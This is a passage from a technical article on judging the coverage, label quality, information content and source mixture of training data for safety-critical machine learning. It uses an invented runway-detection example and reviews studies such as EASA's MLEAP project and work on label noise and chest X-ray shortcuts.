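The equation holds for any division of inputs into two groups. It gives what Pal and colleagues call an accuracy ceiling only once someone supplies a figure for accuracy in the blind states. Nobody can measure that figure, because those states have no records, so the 60% is an assumption. Replacing it with 0% and then 100% shows that overall accuracy must lie between 93.1% and 99.1%. To average at least 95%, the model needs to be right in about a third of the unseen cases. Applying the equation this way is more useful, because an engineer can judge whether one in three is plausible for, say, fog at an unfamiliar airport.

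To account for consequences, Pal and colleagues multiply each state's probability in the same sum by a weight for how serious an error in that state would be. In their example with wrist-worn motion sensors, the threshold is 150 records. Climbing stairs has 134 records and a weight of 0.6, and falling backwards has 122 records and a weight of 1. Falling backwards is slightly rarer in the data but contributes more to the weighted total (0.073 against 0.048).

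### Testing the 95% result

Pal and colleagues measured blind-spot mass in 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities from the wrist sensors and in a public sample of 275 admissions from a hospital database. For the admissions, they defined the state by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. With a threshold of five records, blind-spot mass was 94.9% in both datasets. They conclude that such gaps are a general property of deployed machine learning and that people in other fields should expect similar curves.

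The agreement is less informative than it looks, because the wrist-sensor result depends on how finely Pal and colleagues divided the states. They split each activity by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement. If they had used activity alone, there would have been only 12 states. At most 11 of those could have had fewer than five recordings each, which is at most 44 of the 1,674 recordings, so blind-spot mass could not have exceeded 3%. To reach 95% with the same recordings and threshold, the finer division must have produced roughly 400 occupied states or more. Pal and colleagues show the same effect in PAMAP2, a public data set of body-worn sensor recordings, where blind-spot mass rose as they refined 14 activity states into 44 and then 78.

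Much of the hospital result is due to the small sample. Only 14 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that occurred at least five times, so at most two codes reached that threshold. In a sample of fewer than five admissions, blind-spot mass would have been 100% at any hospital.

A calculation with the invented runway ODD separates the two effects. Assume that all states are equally common and that each flight falls into one of them at random:

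| Flights recorded | States | Expected blind-spot mass at a threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 54 | 5% |
| 100 | 54 | 96% |
| 500 | 540 (each state split into ten) | more than 99% |

The aircraft, route and model are the same in every row, so blind-spot mass is useful for comparing data sets under one fixed list of states and one threshold, but a figure of 95% alone is weak evidence of danger. Engineers should separate two states only if the model might perform differently in them. Pal and colleagues suggest merging states by normalising the data, for example by correcting for a sensor's orientation so that a movement gives the same readings at any tilt.

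The threshold of five records per state also needs evidence. Pal and colleagues don't show that accuracy falls when a state has fewer records. Their test of the wrist-sensor model could hardly have shown this, because it used five test recordings per activity, so a single error changes an activity's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

Their calculation also differs from the Good–Turing estimates described in the abstract. The methods section uses each state's share of the records, N(x)/n, as its probability, so every unseen state has a probability of zero, and with τ = 1 the answer is always zero. Good–Turing estimation gives all the states seen exactly r times a combined probability of (r + 1)fᵣ₊₁/n, where fᵣ₊₁ is the number of states seen r + 1 times. Summing this for r = 0 to 4 gives the share of records in states with five or fewer records, whereas the simpler method gives the share in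 states with four or fewer. The simpler method therefore can't have inflated the 95%, but it is the wrong choice when the unseen states are the main concern.

### What the sample must look like

Good–Turing estimation assumes that the records are independent draws from the conditions of use. Video frames from the same flight are not independent. If the runway team counted 100 frames from each of its 500 flights as separate records, almost every state would occur at least 100 times. The number of states seen only once would drop to nearly zero, and so would the estimate, although the team had flown no new approaches. The team should therefore count flights instead of frames. The PAMAP2 recordings have a milder form of this problem because each five-second window overlaps the next by half and all the windows come from two people.

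The other part of the assumption, that the data have the same mix of conditions as the intended use, is harder to satisfy. If all 500 pilot flights took place in summer, the 6% is the chance that another summer flight will meet something new, and it can't be applied to winter flights. Pal and colleagues say that engineers can compute blind-spot mass before deployment, from the training or calibration data. That works only if those data meet this condition, and training data often don't, sometimes for good reason. A team that deliberately collected 100 images of each of the 54 runway combinations would have no once-seen states and an estimate of zero, whatever the aircraft met later.

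A better calculation takes the frequency of each state from the pilot flights and the number of supporting records from the training set. If 20 of the 500 invented pilot flights fell into the 16 fog combinations missing from the training data, about 4% of use would have no support in training. States missing from both data sets could add to this by at most the Good–Turing estimate. The calculation still assumes that the pilot flights resemble later ones, so the team should spread them over seasons and airports.

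### Tools that the MLEAP project tried

All these calculations need a table of conditions for each record. Many image and sound data sets have no such table, so engineers have looked for tools that work on the raw data or on a trained model. The widest trial in aviation is MLEAP, a two-year research project that EASA commissioned from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), gives the contractors' views, which aren't necessarily EASA's. The team reviewed more than 80 references on completeness, EASA's word for coverage, and on representativeness. It then tried a shortlist of methods, first on small, familiar data sets and later on aviation data.

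In 2019, Asudeh and colleagues published one of the clearer methods, a search for the most general combinations of values that have too few records. In the invented fog data, it would reduce the 16 missing combinations to four patterns, which are fog at dusk, at night, at the middle distance and at the far distance. An engineer can act on that list more easily than on a coverage of 70%. The MLEAP team tried the search on a table of 891 *Titanic* passengers and found it useful for describing a data set, but the groups it flagged changed with the threshold for too few records. The search also needs categories, so someone must first divide continuous values into intervals, and the team considered it impractical for raw images or text.

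To check representativeness, the team compared shares in the data with shares in the population. In a collection of air traffic control speech, women spoke 25% of the recordings, but they make up only 4.9% of pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians worldwide, and the team judged the representation inadequate. Women spoke 5.6% of the pilot recordings, close to the reference figure of about 5%, but 49.5% of the controller recordings, against a reference of 20%. Almost all of the mismatch is therefore in the controller recordings, which a check on gender alone would not reveal.

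A data set that is less representative of use can still be better for training, so whether the mismatch is a fault depends on the purpose. If a speech recogniser's training data contain a larger share of women's voices than it will receive in use, the data cover those voices better, and engineers can correct an average score by reweighting it, as in the earlier calculation for dusk approaches. EASA's report describes the loss of representativeness as a necessary trade-off, because a model may need extra examples of rare cases to learn them.

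The methods for data without such labels were less useful. For speech, the team converted recordings into lists of numbers and scored how closely two sets matched. Two identical sets of three recordings should have scored 1, but in successive runs they scored 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66, apparently because the conversion varied from run to run. A different conversion raised the score to 0.96. Comparing two sets of three recordings took ten minutes, so the method is too slow for large collections.

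Another method, principal component analysis, compresses many variables into a few so that people can look for gaps in a plot. In preliminary tests on data for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, the plot had gaps that the team couldn't explain. Later the team ran the simplest kind of per-parameter check, counting the distinct values of each variable, and found between 5 and 12 for five of them and about 40 for the other three. The small number of distinct values probably explains the gaps.

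The team also used trained models to examine the data. On the MNIST digits, it measured neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen level. The test and validation sets gave almost the same curves, which suggests that the sets were similar. However, at some levels the misclassified digits activated more neurons than the correctly classified ones, so high neuron coverage isn't a sign of safety. The team also tried Cleanlab, a commercial tool with an open-source version that lists outliers and other suspect records. With a classifier that was 97% accurate, many of the outliers were digits that were hard to read. With a 75% accurate classifier, they were mostly clear digits that were difficult only for that model. Such tools therefore work best late in development, when changing the data costs more.

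EASA's *MLEAP* executive summary reports that most of the tools weren't designed to measure completeness or representativeness, and none gave a direct figure for either. The team had identified more than 15 factors that affect these properties, including labelling, sampling and the number of variables. No tool could isolate even a few of them, so an engineer who gets a poor result still has to work out the cause. The tools gave reasonable support for classification tasks but much less for transcription.

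Better software would solve only part of this problem. To measure completeness and representativeness objectively, engineers would need to know everything that can occur in use and how often it occurs. They often collect data because they don't know these things. The MLEAP team recommends combining several methods, some that check the data against the ODD before training and others that use the trained model afterwards. As a first step, it would ask developers to document how they assessed completeness and representativeness and why they chose those methods, so that independent experts can judge whether the work is sufficient.

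## Checking the quality of records and labels

A coverage count doesn't measure whether records are correct. An image tagged as fog at dusk counts toward that combination even if the tag is wrong or an annotator marked the runway's corners in the wrong place. Engineers therefore also check the records themselves, usually starting with their origin, because several later checks depend on it.

### Checks on the records

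Provenance is the history of a record: who collected it, when, with what equipment and software, and who labelled it. *Smart Data Portfolios* (Yalta and Yalta, 2026) describes datasheets, which document a data set's provenance, composition, collection method and intended uses. If a camera turns out to be faulty, engineers can use provenance to find every image it took, but not to determine whether a particular record is true.

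The next check is on units and sensor calibration. Suppose one supplier of the invented runway images recorded distance in kilometres instead of nautical miles. An image taken at 2.5 km, or 1.35 nautical miles, is entered in the table as 2.5. That is within the permitted range of 1 to 3, so a range check misses the error, and the coverage count puts a near image in the far group. Comparing the recorded distance with the runway's width in the image reveals the error, because the runway looks 1.85 times as wide as it should at that distance. Checking calibration requires a reference from outside the data. If one camera took all the images and made every scene slightly too dark, comparing the images with one another would not reveal the error.

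Rules against impossible values catch typing errors and broken sensors, especially when a rule links two fields. For example, a rule might reject any image tagged as daylight with a local time of midnight. It would also reject valid images from northern Norway in June, so someone should review the rejected records before deleting them.

Missing values are hard to count once software has filled them in. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. If the step that matches customers to their listening records fails, the software enters zero activity, which is also the correct value for someone who has stopped listening. The two cases look the same in the table, so the software has to record whether the match succeeded.

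Leest and colleagues also gave trained models faulty data and measured the effect. For a model that predicted trip durations, they used R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. Missing values changed R² by about 0.07 on average, and outdated values changed it by less than 0.01. Faults in how the software converted source data into features, such as using a different scale, changed it by 0.69. The number of affected records is a poor guide to the harm. In one simulated week of the music example, a failed match affected a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would barely have helped.

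Duplicates matter most when copies of a record appear in both the training and test sets, a fault called leakage. Suppose the invented team has 100 frames from each of 500 approaches and puts a random 10% of all frames in the test set. A typical test frame would have about 90 near-copies in the training set, so the score would mostly measure how well the model has memorized those approaches. Comparing files finds exact copies, and a similarity search finds near-copies, but neither reliably finds two different-looking images of the same runway. Assigning whole approaches or whole airports to one set prevents the leak if the provenance records link each frame to its approach or airport.

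### Agreement between annotators

To check labels, engineers ask several people to label the same records independently. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common. Suppose two annotators for the invented first stage, which decides whether a runway is in view, each report a runway in 10% of images. If they answered at random at those rates, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of images. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

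κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. An observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.10/0.18, or 0.56.

Comparing annotators' labels can't reveal mistakes that they all make. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, used a version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in which three people had labelled each image. Picking one of the three labels at random was wrong for 17.2% of images, and a majority vote was wrong for 9.0%. If the three people's mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every image, the vote would have been wrong for at most 7.9%. The higher figure suggests that people tend to be wrong about the same images. For the runway corners, surveyed airport coordinates would be a better check than a fourth annotator.

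### Marks that reveal the source

A record can also contain a mark of its origin, such as a hospital's stamp on an X-ray or the blur from a smudge on a camera lens. These marks make a model less reliable when the sources also differ in how often each label occurs. Suppose camera A took half of the invented first-stage images and camera B took the other half, and that 90% of camera A's images contain a runway but only 10% of camera B's do. A model that reports a runway whenever it detects camera A's smudge, and no runway otherwise, is right on 90% of held-out images. On an aircraft that carries camera A, the model reports a runway in every image, so its accuracy is 40% if only 40% of those images contain one.

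Engineers can look for such marks by training a simple model to predict the source from the input and then comparing how often each answer occurs in each source. *UNMASK* (2026) separates the attributes linked to the answer in the data from the smaller set that a model uses. Engineers could test whether the model uses the smudge by pasting it into camera B's images and seeing whether the predictions change.

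Randomly held-out data don't reveal the smudge because they have the same mix of cameras as the training data. They don't reveal the dark camera or the annotators' shared mistakes either, since a model that repeats a shared mistake is scored as correct. Random label errors are easier to notice because they lower the score. If 10% of the held-out labels for a yes-or-no question are wrong at random, even a perfect model scores only about 90%. Holding out every image from one camera reveals faults specific to the other cameras, but not a fault that all the cameras share.

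### When better held-out scores mean better performance elsewhere

Held-out scores have nevertheless often been a good guide to which of several models will work best on new data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out images from its training distribution and on images from a different one. They then rescaled both accuracies with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In most of their comparisons, the results fell close to a straight line:

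Φ⁻¹(accuracy outside) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy inside) + b.

The line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and tested on a newly collected version of it. It explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line.

The line can be used to rank models but not to judge whether any of them is good enough, because a and b are unknown until someone tests models on the new distribution. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) found in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* that accuracy on the training distribution was the best single predictor of accuracy elsewhere if no shifted data were available. Results on other shifted data sets predicted it even better.

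Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Among models that were 95% accurate at detecting tumours in tissue images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real data sets on which models that did better on the training distribution did worse outside it. They argue that earlier studies could have missed this because of the models they chose to compare.

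*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) concludes that most leading benchmarks don't include harmful changes in spurious features. On such a benchmark, a straight-line relationship between accuracy inside and outside the training distribution is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores spurious features such as camera smudges.

### How label noise can reverse the relation

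In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe conditions in which models with higher held-out accuracy can have lower accuracy outside the training distribution. This can happen when the training data contain wrong labels, the models fit all of those labels, and the inputs have many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct answer.

Suppose someone labelled a clear training image of a runway "no runway". The model can fit that label only by giving weight to something other than the runway's shape, such as a pattern of clouds. In held-out images from the same distribution, clouds and other nuisance features vary in all directions, and their effects mostly cancel out. After a distribution shift, many of these features can change together and reverse the model's answer.

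Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Let m be the number of nuisance features with non-zero weights, whose sizes lie between τ and M. The shift changes only nuisance features. On average it pushes against the weights with strength γ, and σ measures its random variation. If C is the highest total before the shift and is less than mτγ, the probability that a "yes" becomes a "no" is at least

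1 − exp(−m(τγ − C/m)² / 2σ²M²).

In the proof, the shift lowers the total by at least mτγ on average, where m is the number of nuisance features. The average reduction grows in proportion to m, while the random variation around it grows only with the square root of m. With enough nuisance features, the average reduction therefore outweighs both the original total and the random variation. For example, with weights of 0.1, γ = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and C = 0.5, at least 71% of "yes" answers flip when there are 40 nuisance features, and more than 99.9% flip when there are 100.

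When some labels are wrong, adding more data can make a model less accurate outside the training distribution. If 20% of labels are wrong, 300 records contain 60 errors and 3,000 contain 600, so a model that fits every error has to use more nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues simulated this effect with 300 features, only one of them informative, and 20% wrong labels. As the training set grew, accuracy rose on the original distribution and fell on the shifted one. With correct labels, accuracy rose on both.

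The simulated shift was unusually harmful because Sanyal and colleagues moved each nuisance feature in the direction that hurt the trained model's performance. When they turned the shift away from that direction, the usual positive relation gradually returned. There is no particular reason to expect a change of season or camera to line up with a model's weights, so ordinary shifts should often do less damage.

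They also tested two image data sets whose shifts were less artificial. In one, networks had to decide whether a coloured handwritten digit was below five, and the link between colour and label was weaker in the test data than in the training data. The relation was positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were.

The other experiment used about 400 networks trained on satellite images. In 90% of the training images, the kind of object matched a particular region of the world, and half of the labels were wrong. Among networks that fitted every training label, those with higher accuracy on the training distribution had lower accuracy on later images. With correct labels, the correlation was positive, so the link with region alone did not reverse it. Label noise without that link produced almost no correlation. Sanyal and colleagues show these results as scatter plots without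 correlation coefficients, so the direction of the correlations is clearer than their strength.

A noise rate of 50% is high compared with the 9% to 40% in the human-labelled and web-collected data sets that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used. The reversal also disappeared when training stopped before the satellite networks had fitted every wrong label, although the positive relation was weaker than with correct labels. Stopping early is therefore an easy precaution when engineers suspect label errors.

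Lu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, observed a similar effect at a lower noise rate. They changed 25% of the training labels in a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. As training continued, accuracy on the familiar styles stayed the same while accuracy on an unfamiliar style gradually fell. An engineer who watched only the familiar styles would have had no reason to stop training. The result comes from one network and one collection, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how common the problem is.

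### Chest X-rays from another hospital

Medical imaging is the best-known setting for this problem. In 2018, Zech and colleagues reported that a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays performed differently across hospitals. Researchers have since studied how such models use hospital-specific signals.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. They trained the models on images from four public collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on familiar images correlated with accuracy on new images at +0.86, which looks like accuracy on the line.

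They then searched for a group of new images where the correlation was as negative as possible. In a group of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60. The overall correlation can still be positive if the better models gain enough on the remaining images. For example, a model that is 2 percentage points worse on 77% of images and 15 points better on the other 23% is about 2 points better overall.

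MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes some of the best models at one hospital as the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. That figure comes from a search for the largest such group, and a negative correlation between models' accuracy at the two hospitals doesn't show how much less accurate any patient's diagnosis was. The search alone doesn't explain the result, because Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation on others. The correlation stayed positive in random groups of images and was almost zero in the images that models most often got wrong.

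In the selected group, 68% of patients were in the category "Pleural Other", which covers conditions of the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% overall. The group also differed in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. None of these differences proves which feature the models relied on. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that models can predict a patient's race from X-ray features that people cannot yet see, so looking for visible stamps won't find every mark. Comparing accuracy across patient groups can show where a model fails even when the cause is unknown.

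### Label noise and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Label errors can also weaken safeguards such as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which score how unusual each input looks so that a system can reject the most unusual ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues applied 20 such detectors to 396 image classifiers trained with correct or partly wrong labels. They measured the probability that a detector scores an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect detector.

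On CIFAR-10, a detector that compares each image with the most similar training images scored 93.6% with correct labels, 90.1% with 9% wrong labels and 86.3% with 40% wrong labels. But on a set of clothing photographs, a different detector scored higher with 38% wrong labels (91.0%) than with correct ones (87.1%).

Most detectors had trouble separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier got wrong. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) measured this on classifiers trained in 56 different ways. The nearest-image detector scored 89.1% for familiar images that the classifier got right and 84.0% for those it got wrong. A detector's overall score is the average of these two, weighted by how common each kind of image is, so a less accurate classifier usually lowers it. Another detector, which uses relations between features inside the network, scored 89.7% on both kinds.

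This confusion would make the invented runway system reject difficult but valid images, such as those taken in fog, along with unfamiliar ones. In the same experiments, detection improved as the classifier's accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of a standard network, but then tended to get worse, because some training methods that raise accuracy also make the network represent familiar and unfamiliar images more similarly.

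### When cleaning removes valid cases

Software that searches for wrong labels has the same difficulty, since it often flags records whose labels differ from a model's predictions. Some of those labels are wrong, but others are correct and belong to rare cases that the model hasn't learned.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 invented training images show fog, and 3% of labels are wrong in both fog and clear weather. A cleaning tool flags 90% of the wrong labels, 1% of the correctly labelled clear images and half of the correctly labelled fog images. Deleting everything it flags has this effect:

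| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 10,000 | 9,538 |
| Wrong labels | 300 | 30 |
| Fog images | 200 | 98 |

The team removes less than 5% of its data. This eliminates nine-tenths of the label errors, but also half of the fog images. If the team cleans the test set the same way, the score rises, partly because the hardest fog images are gone.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. *Noise-Aware Generalization* compares training methods on several photograph collections. A method designed for noisy labels scored 82.6% on unfamiliar collections, against 84.6% for ordinary training, and was also slightly worse on familiar ones. This shows that handling label noise can make performance worse, but that method doesn't work by deleting records. Another method, which used the known source of each image to help find wrong labels, reached 89.0%.

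Deleting rare cases also makes it harder to choose between models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested ways to stop models from relying on spurious features. In all but one of its data sets, the rare groups had only two samples each, and validation scores substantially overstated performance on the test data. Chance alone can cause this. A model that is right half the time has a 25% chance of getting both samples right. Among ten such models with independent errors, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets both right.

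Instead of deleting a suspect record, a team can keep the input and discard only its label. Lu and Wang did this with a method that learns from labelled and unlabelled images together, and accuracy on the unfamiliar style was 85.2%, compared with 83.2% when training used all the original labels. A rare condition such as fog may have only a few hundred images, so a person can check each flagged label and correct it. The team should also repeat the coverage count after cleaning, because cleaning can delete half of the fog images while removing only 4.6% of all records, as in the invented example.

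## Judging information content and deciding what to collect

A data set of correct records can still contain little information if many of them repeat one another. For *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had real landing images from 27 US airports but trained on only 1,000 of the images, because those from the same airport were so similar. Engineers therefore need to know how much new information each existing record adds before they pay for more data.

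### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent, equally weighted records that would give the same statistical precision as the data at hand. Suppose the records come in groups of m, and any two records in a group have correlation ρ. An average over the data then has a larger variance than it would with independent records, by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

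design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The 1 is the record's own variance, and each of the m − 1 other records in its group adds ρ times that variance.

Suppose the invented runway team measures accuracy on 10,000 frames, 25 from each of 400 flights, and the model's errors within a flight have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.5 = 13, so the effective sample size is 10,000/13, or about 770. If the measured accuracy is 98.1%, the margin of error is about ±0.96 percentage points. With 10,000 independent frames, it would be ±0.27.

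Taking 100 frames from each flight would quadruple the data but raise the effective size only to about 790, and more frames per flight could never raise it above 400/0.5 = 800. Spreading the original 10,000 frames over 800 flights would raise it to about 1,480.

The correlation depends on what the team wants to learn. All the frames from one flight share its weather, so the data contain only 400 examples of weather. If the flights used ten airports, the data contain ten examples of airports. Distance changes from frame to frame, so the same data contain much more information about distance. The formula describes the precision of an average and is only a rough guide to what a model can learn. It is still useful for identifying which kind of repetition to look for.

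### Correcting the proportions by weighting

Importance weighting adjusts training data or test scores to the proportions expected in use. It multiplies each record's loss by

w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

where p(x) is how often input x occurs in the data and q(x) is how often it occurs in use. Suppose fog makes up 1% of 10,000 images, which for now are independent, and the aircraft moves to a route where fog makes up 10%. Each of the 100 fog images gets a weight of 0.10/0.01 = 10, and each of the others gets 0.90/0.99, about 0.91. The effective size is

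(Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / 18,182 ≈ 5,500.

Weighting corrects the average but cuts the effective sample size almost in half, because the result now depends heavily on a few images. The formula assumes that the loss has the same variance in both kinds of weather. If the model is right on 99% of the other images and 80% of the fog images, the effective sample size for overall accuracy is only about 1,700. The accuracy in fog has a margin of error of about ±8 points, which weighting cannot reduce. If the 100 fog images came from four flights with the correlation assumed above, they provide about as much information as eight independent images.

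Weighting images by weather assumes that fog looks the same in the training data as in use, and that the correct answer for a given image doesn't change. Weighting may also have little effect on training if the network already fits every image, because the loss being multiplied is close to zero. It can't help with conditions that have no records, because p(x) is zero there.

### Variety against volume

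Datta (2026), in *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction*, offers a small example from materials science. The model predicts how strongly a crystal's refractive index responds to an electric field, using values that software extracted from published papers. Datta removed every record of one material, trained on the rest and checked whether the model predicted the missing material better than the training average did. The database changed over four versions:

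| Records | Distinct materials | Held-out materials that beat the average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 367 | 10 | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 517 | 15 | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| 400 | 19 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| 448 | 22 | 9 of 13 | 69% |

Datta concludes that generalisation improved with the number of distinct materials rather than the number of records. The third row supports this best, because the model improved even though the database had lost 117 records. The last row has the most successes but a lower success rate than the second, partly because the test also included new materials with few records.

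As Datta points out, this was not a controlled experiment, because the papers, the list of recognised materials and the software that checked the values all changed between versions. The labels were also poor. In a separate check of the extraction software, only about half of the values it accepted matched a hand-checked reference in every field.

Robot learning provides better-controlled evidence. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), people used hand-held grippers to demonstrate tasks such as pouring water, up to 120 times in each of 32 places, with a different object in each. The researchers trained robots on different fractions of the demonstrations from 1 to 32 of these places, then tested the robots in eight new places with new objects.

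Performance kept improving with more pairs of places and objects, but levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. Robots trained on 32 pairs, with 50 demonstrations of each, succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials on four tasks. Using several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference when there were 16.

They also fitted a power law, in which the gap to a perfect score shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of pairs doubles. It predicts that one task would need 1,191 pairs to score 0.99, but this is a long extrapolation from six points, and nobody had tested it. The threshold of 50 demonstrations may also be higher for harder tasks.

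*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of object arrangements covered by 400 demonstrations for a robot arm. The robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions when the demonstrations covered one arrangement, and in 30 of 40 when they covered four. Its score in familiar positions fell slightly, from 40 of 40 to 37 of 40. The four arrangements required different movements in response to the same instruction, so the robot could no longer succeed by repeating one movement.

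Other fixed-budget comparisons found similar results. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a test in which robots generally did better in unfamiliar homes when the same number of training samples came from more locations, ranging from 3 to 104. *EgoVerse* (2026) reports a similar benefit from filming people in more scenes, although it measured an offline score rather than a robot's success. Such experiments are still uncommon, and *Physical AI* (2026) calls for more that vary quantity and diversity independently.

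Variety in training data helps only if what varies matters and the model can detect it. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) argues that some kinds of variety are unimportant or even confusing. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues added scenes mirrored from front to back. These looked much like the originals but required different movements, so they resembled contradictory labels to the model. Success on familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

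The runway team can check its own data in a similar way, by training one model on half the flights with all their frames and another on all the flights with half the frames from each. If only the first does worse at unfamiliar airports than a model trained on all the data, more frames per flight are unlikely to help, and the next batch should come from new flights.

### When an extra source does harm

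Data from another source add variety, but they can also create a spurious correlation that neither source had alone. In the earlier example of two cameras, the smudge predicts the answer only once the team combines the two cameras' images.

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often adding a second data source lowers accuracy, using four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels. They trained models on one collection, then added a second and tested on both. They divided the test images into four groups, by hospital and by whether the disease was present, and compared accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second collection lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though half of the groups came from the added hospital. When they kept the number of training images constant, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of cases.

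The likely cause is that diseases were more common in some collections than others. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of images in one and 1.3% in another, so a model could improve its predictions by recognising the hospital. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the groups where predictions based on the hospital are right and fell where they are wrong. Pneumonia models often got worse, while models for enlarged hearts almost always improved, perhaps because an enlarged heart is easier to see. Discarding images until the disease was equally common in both collections often helped, but sometimes gave worse results than using a single hospital.

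Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested a more extreme mixture. They took all their normal mammograms from a Canadian screening programme and added abnormal ones from elsewhere, so any mark of an outside source indicated an abnormal case. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks an abnormal image above a normal one:

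| Training data | AUC on Canadian images |
|---|---|
| Canadian only | 0.737 |
| Plus abnormal cases from a Chinese collection | 0.644 |
| Plus abnormal cases from scanned films | 0.640 |
| Plus both | 0.620 |

A classifier using the same image features identified the source almost perfectly, so the shortcut was available, but it may not have caused the whole decline. The outside cases also tended to be more obvious than those in screening. Each training batch had a fixed number of abnormal images, so the outside ones probably displaced Canadian ones. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues trained only the last layer of one network, and a fully trained network might behave differently. They acknowledge that their significance tests make the results look more certain than they are by treating the four views from each examination as independent.

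An extra source may also make no difference. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five kinds of network on photographs of the eye. Models trained on two collections had an average AUC of 0.695 on a third, compared with 0.702 for models trained on one. Randomly changing the colours of the training images from a single collection raised the average to 0.754. Colour was evidently part of the difference between collections, and the team could vary it without data from another hospital. This was still well below the AUC of 0.913 on familiar collections, and the models missed more cases of glaucoma at the chosen threshold.

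*CTRL Your Shift* (2025) describes mathematically how pooling data reduces the error due to random noise but adds an error that grows with the strength of the shift and the share of data from the shifted source. A large outside collection can therefore do more harm than a small one. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that sufficiently large language models continued to improve with more data despite differences in the inputs, but suggests that wrong labels or conditional shift could still harm them.

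The best mixture can also depend on where the model will be used. *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization* (2026) reports a small fall-detection experiment in which the highest-scoring combination of sources changed with the target site. *dashi* (2026) recommends checking how much sources overlap before pooling them, and validating models separately for each source. The runway team can repeat its earlier check for signs of the source, then compare models trained with and without the new data.

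### Choosing the next batch

Suppose the runway team has 100 fog images from four flights and can afford 40 more flights on the new route, where 10% of approaches are in fog. The team could choose flights at random, choose flights likely to encounter fog, use the model to select images for labelling, or generate images with a simulator.

Random flights would include about four more in fog. They are a poor way to learn about a rare condition, but the average score on them estimates performance in use without reweighting. They can also reveal conditions that nobody thought to list, such as snow.

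Making all 40 new flights on foggy days would increase the number of fog flights from four to 44. This is the obvious way to fill a gap found by a coverage count, but the new data can be repetitive if all 40 flights use the same airport in the same month.

With several weak conditions, the team also has to decide how to divide its budget. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, compared four methods on five simulated robot tasks. Their own method removes the demonstrations that vary a factor, such as lighting or table height, and adds them back in steps. The team retrains the robot each time and fits a curve to its success rate. It then spends the budget on the factors whose curve predicts the largest gain. The average success rates were:

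| How the team chose the extra demonstrations | 20 extra | 100 extra |
|---|---|---|
| Equally across factors | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| All on the factor with the lowest success rate | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| By weights from an existing optimisation method | 45.0% | 47.2% |
| By predicted gain | 54.9% | 66.9% |

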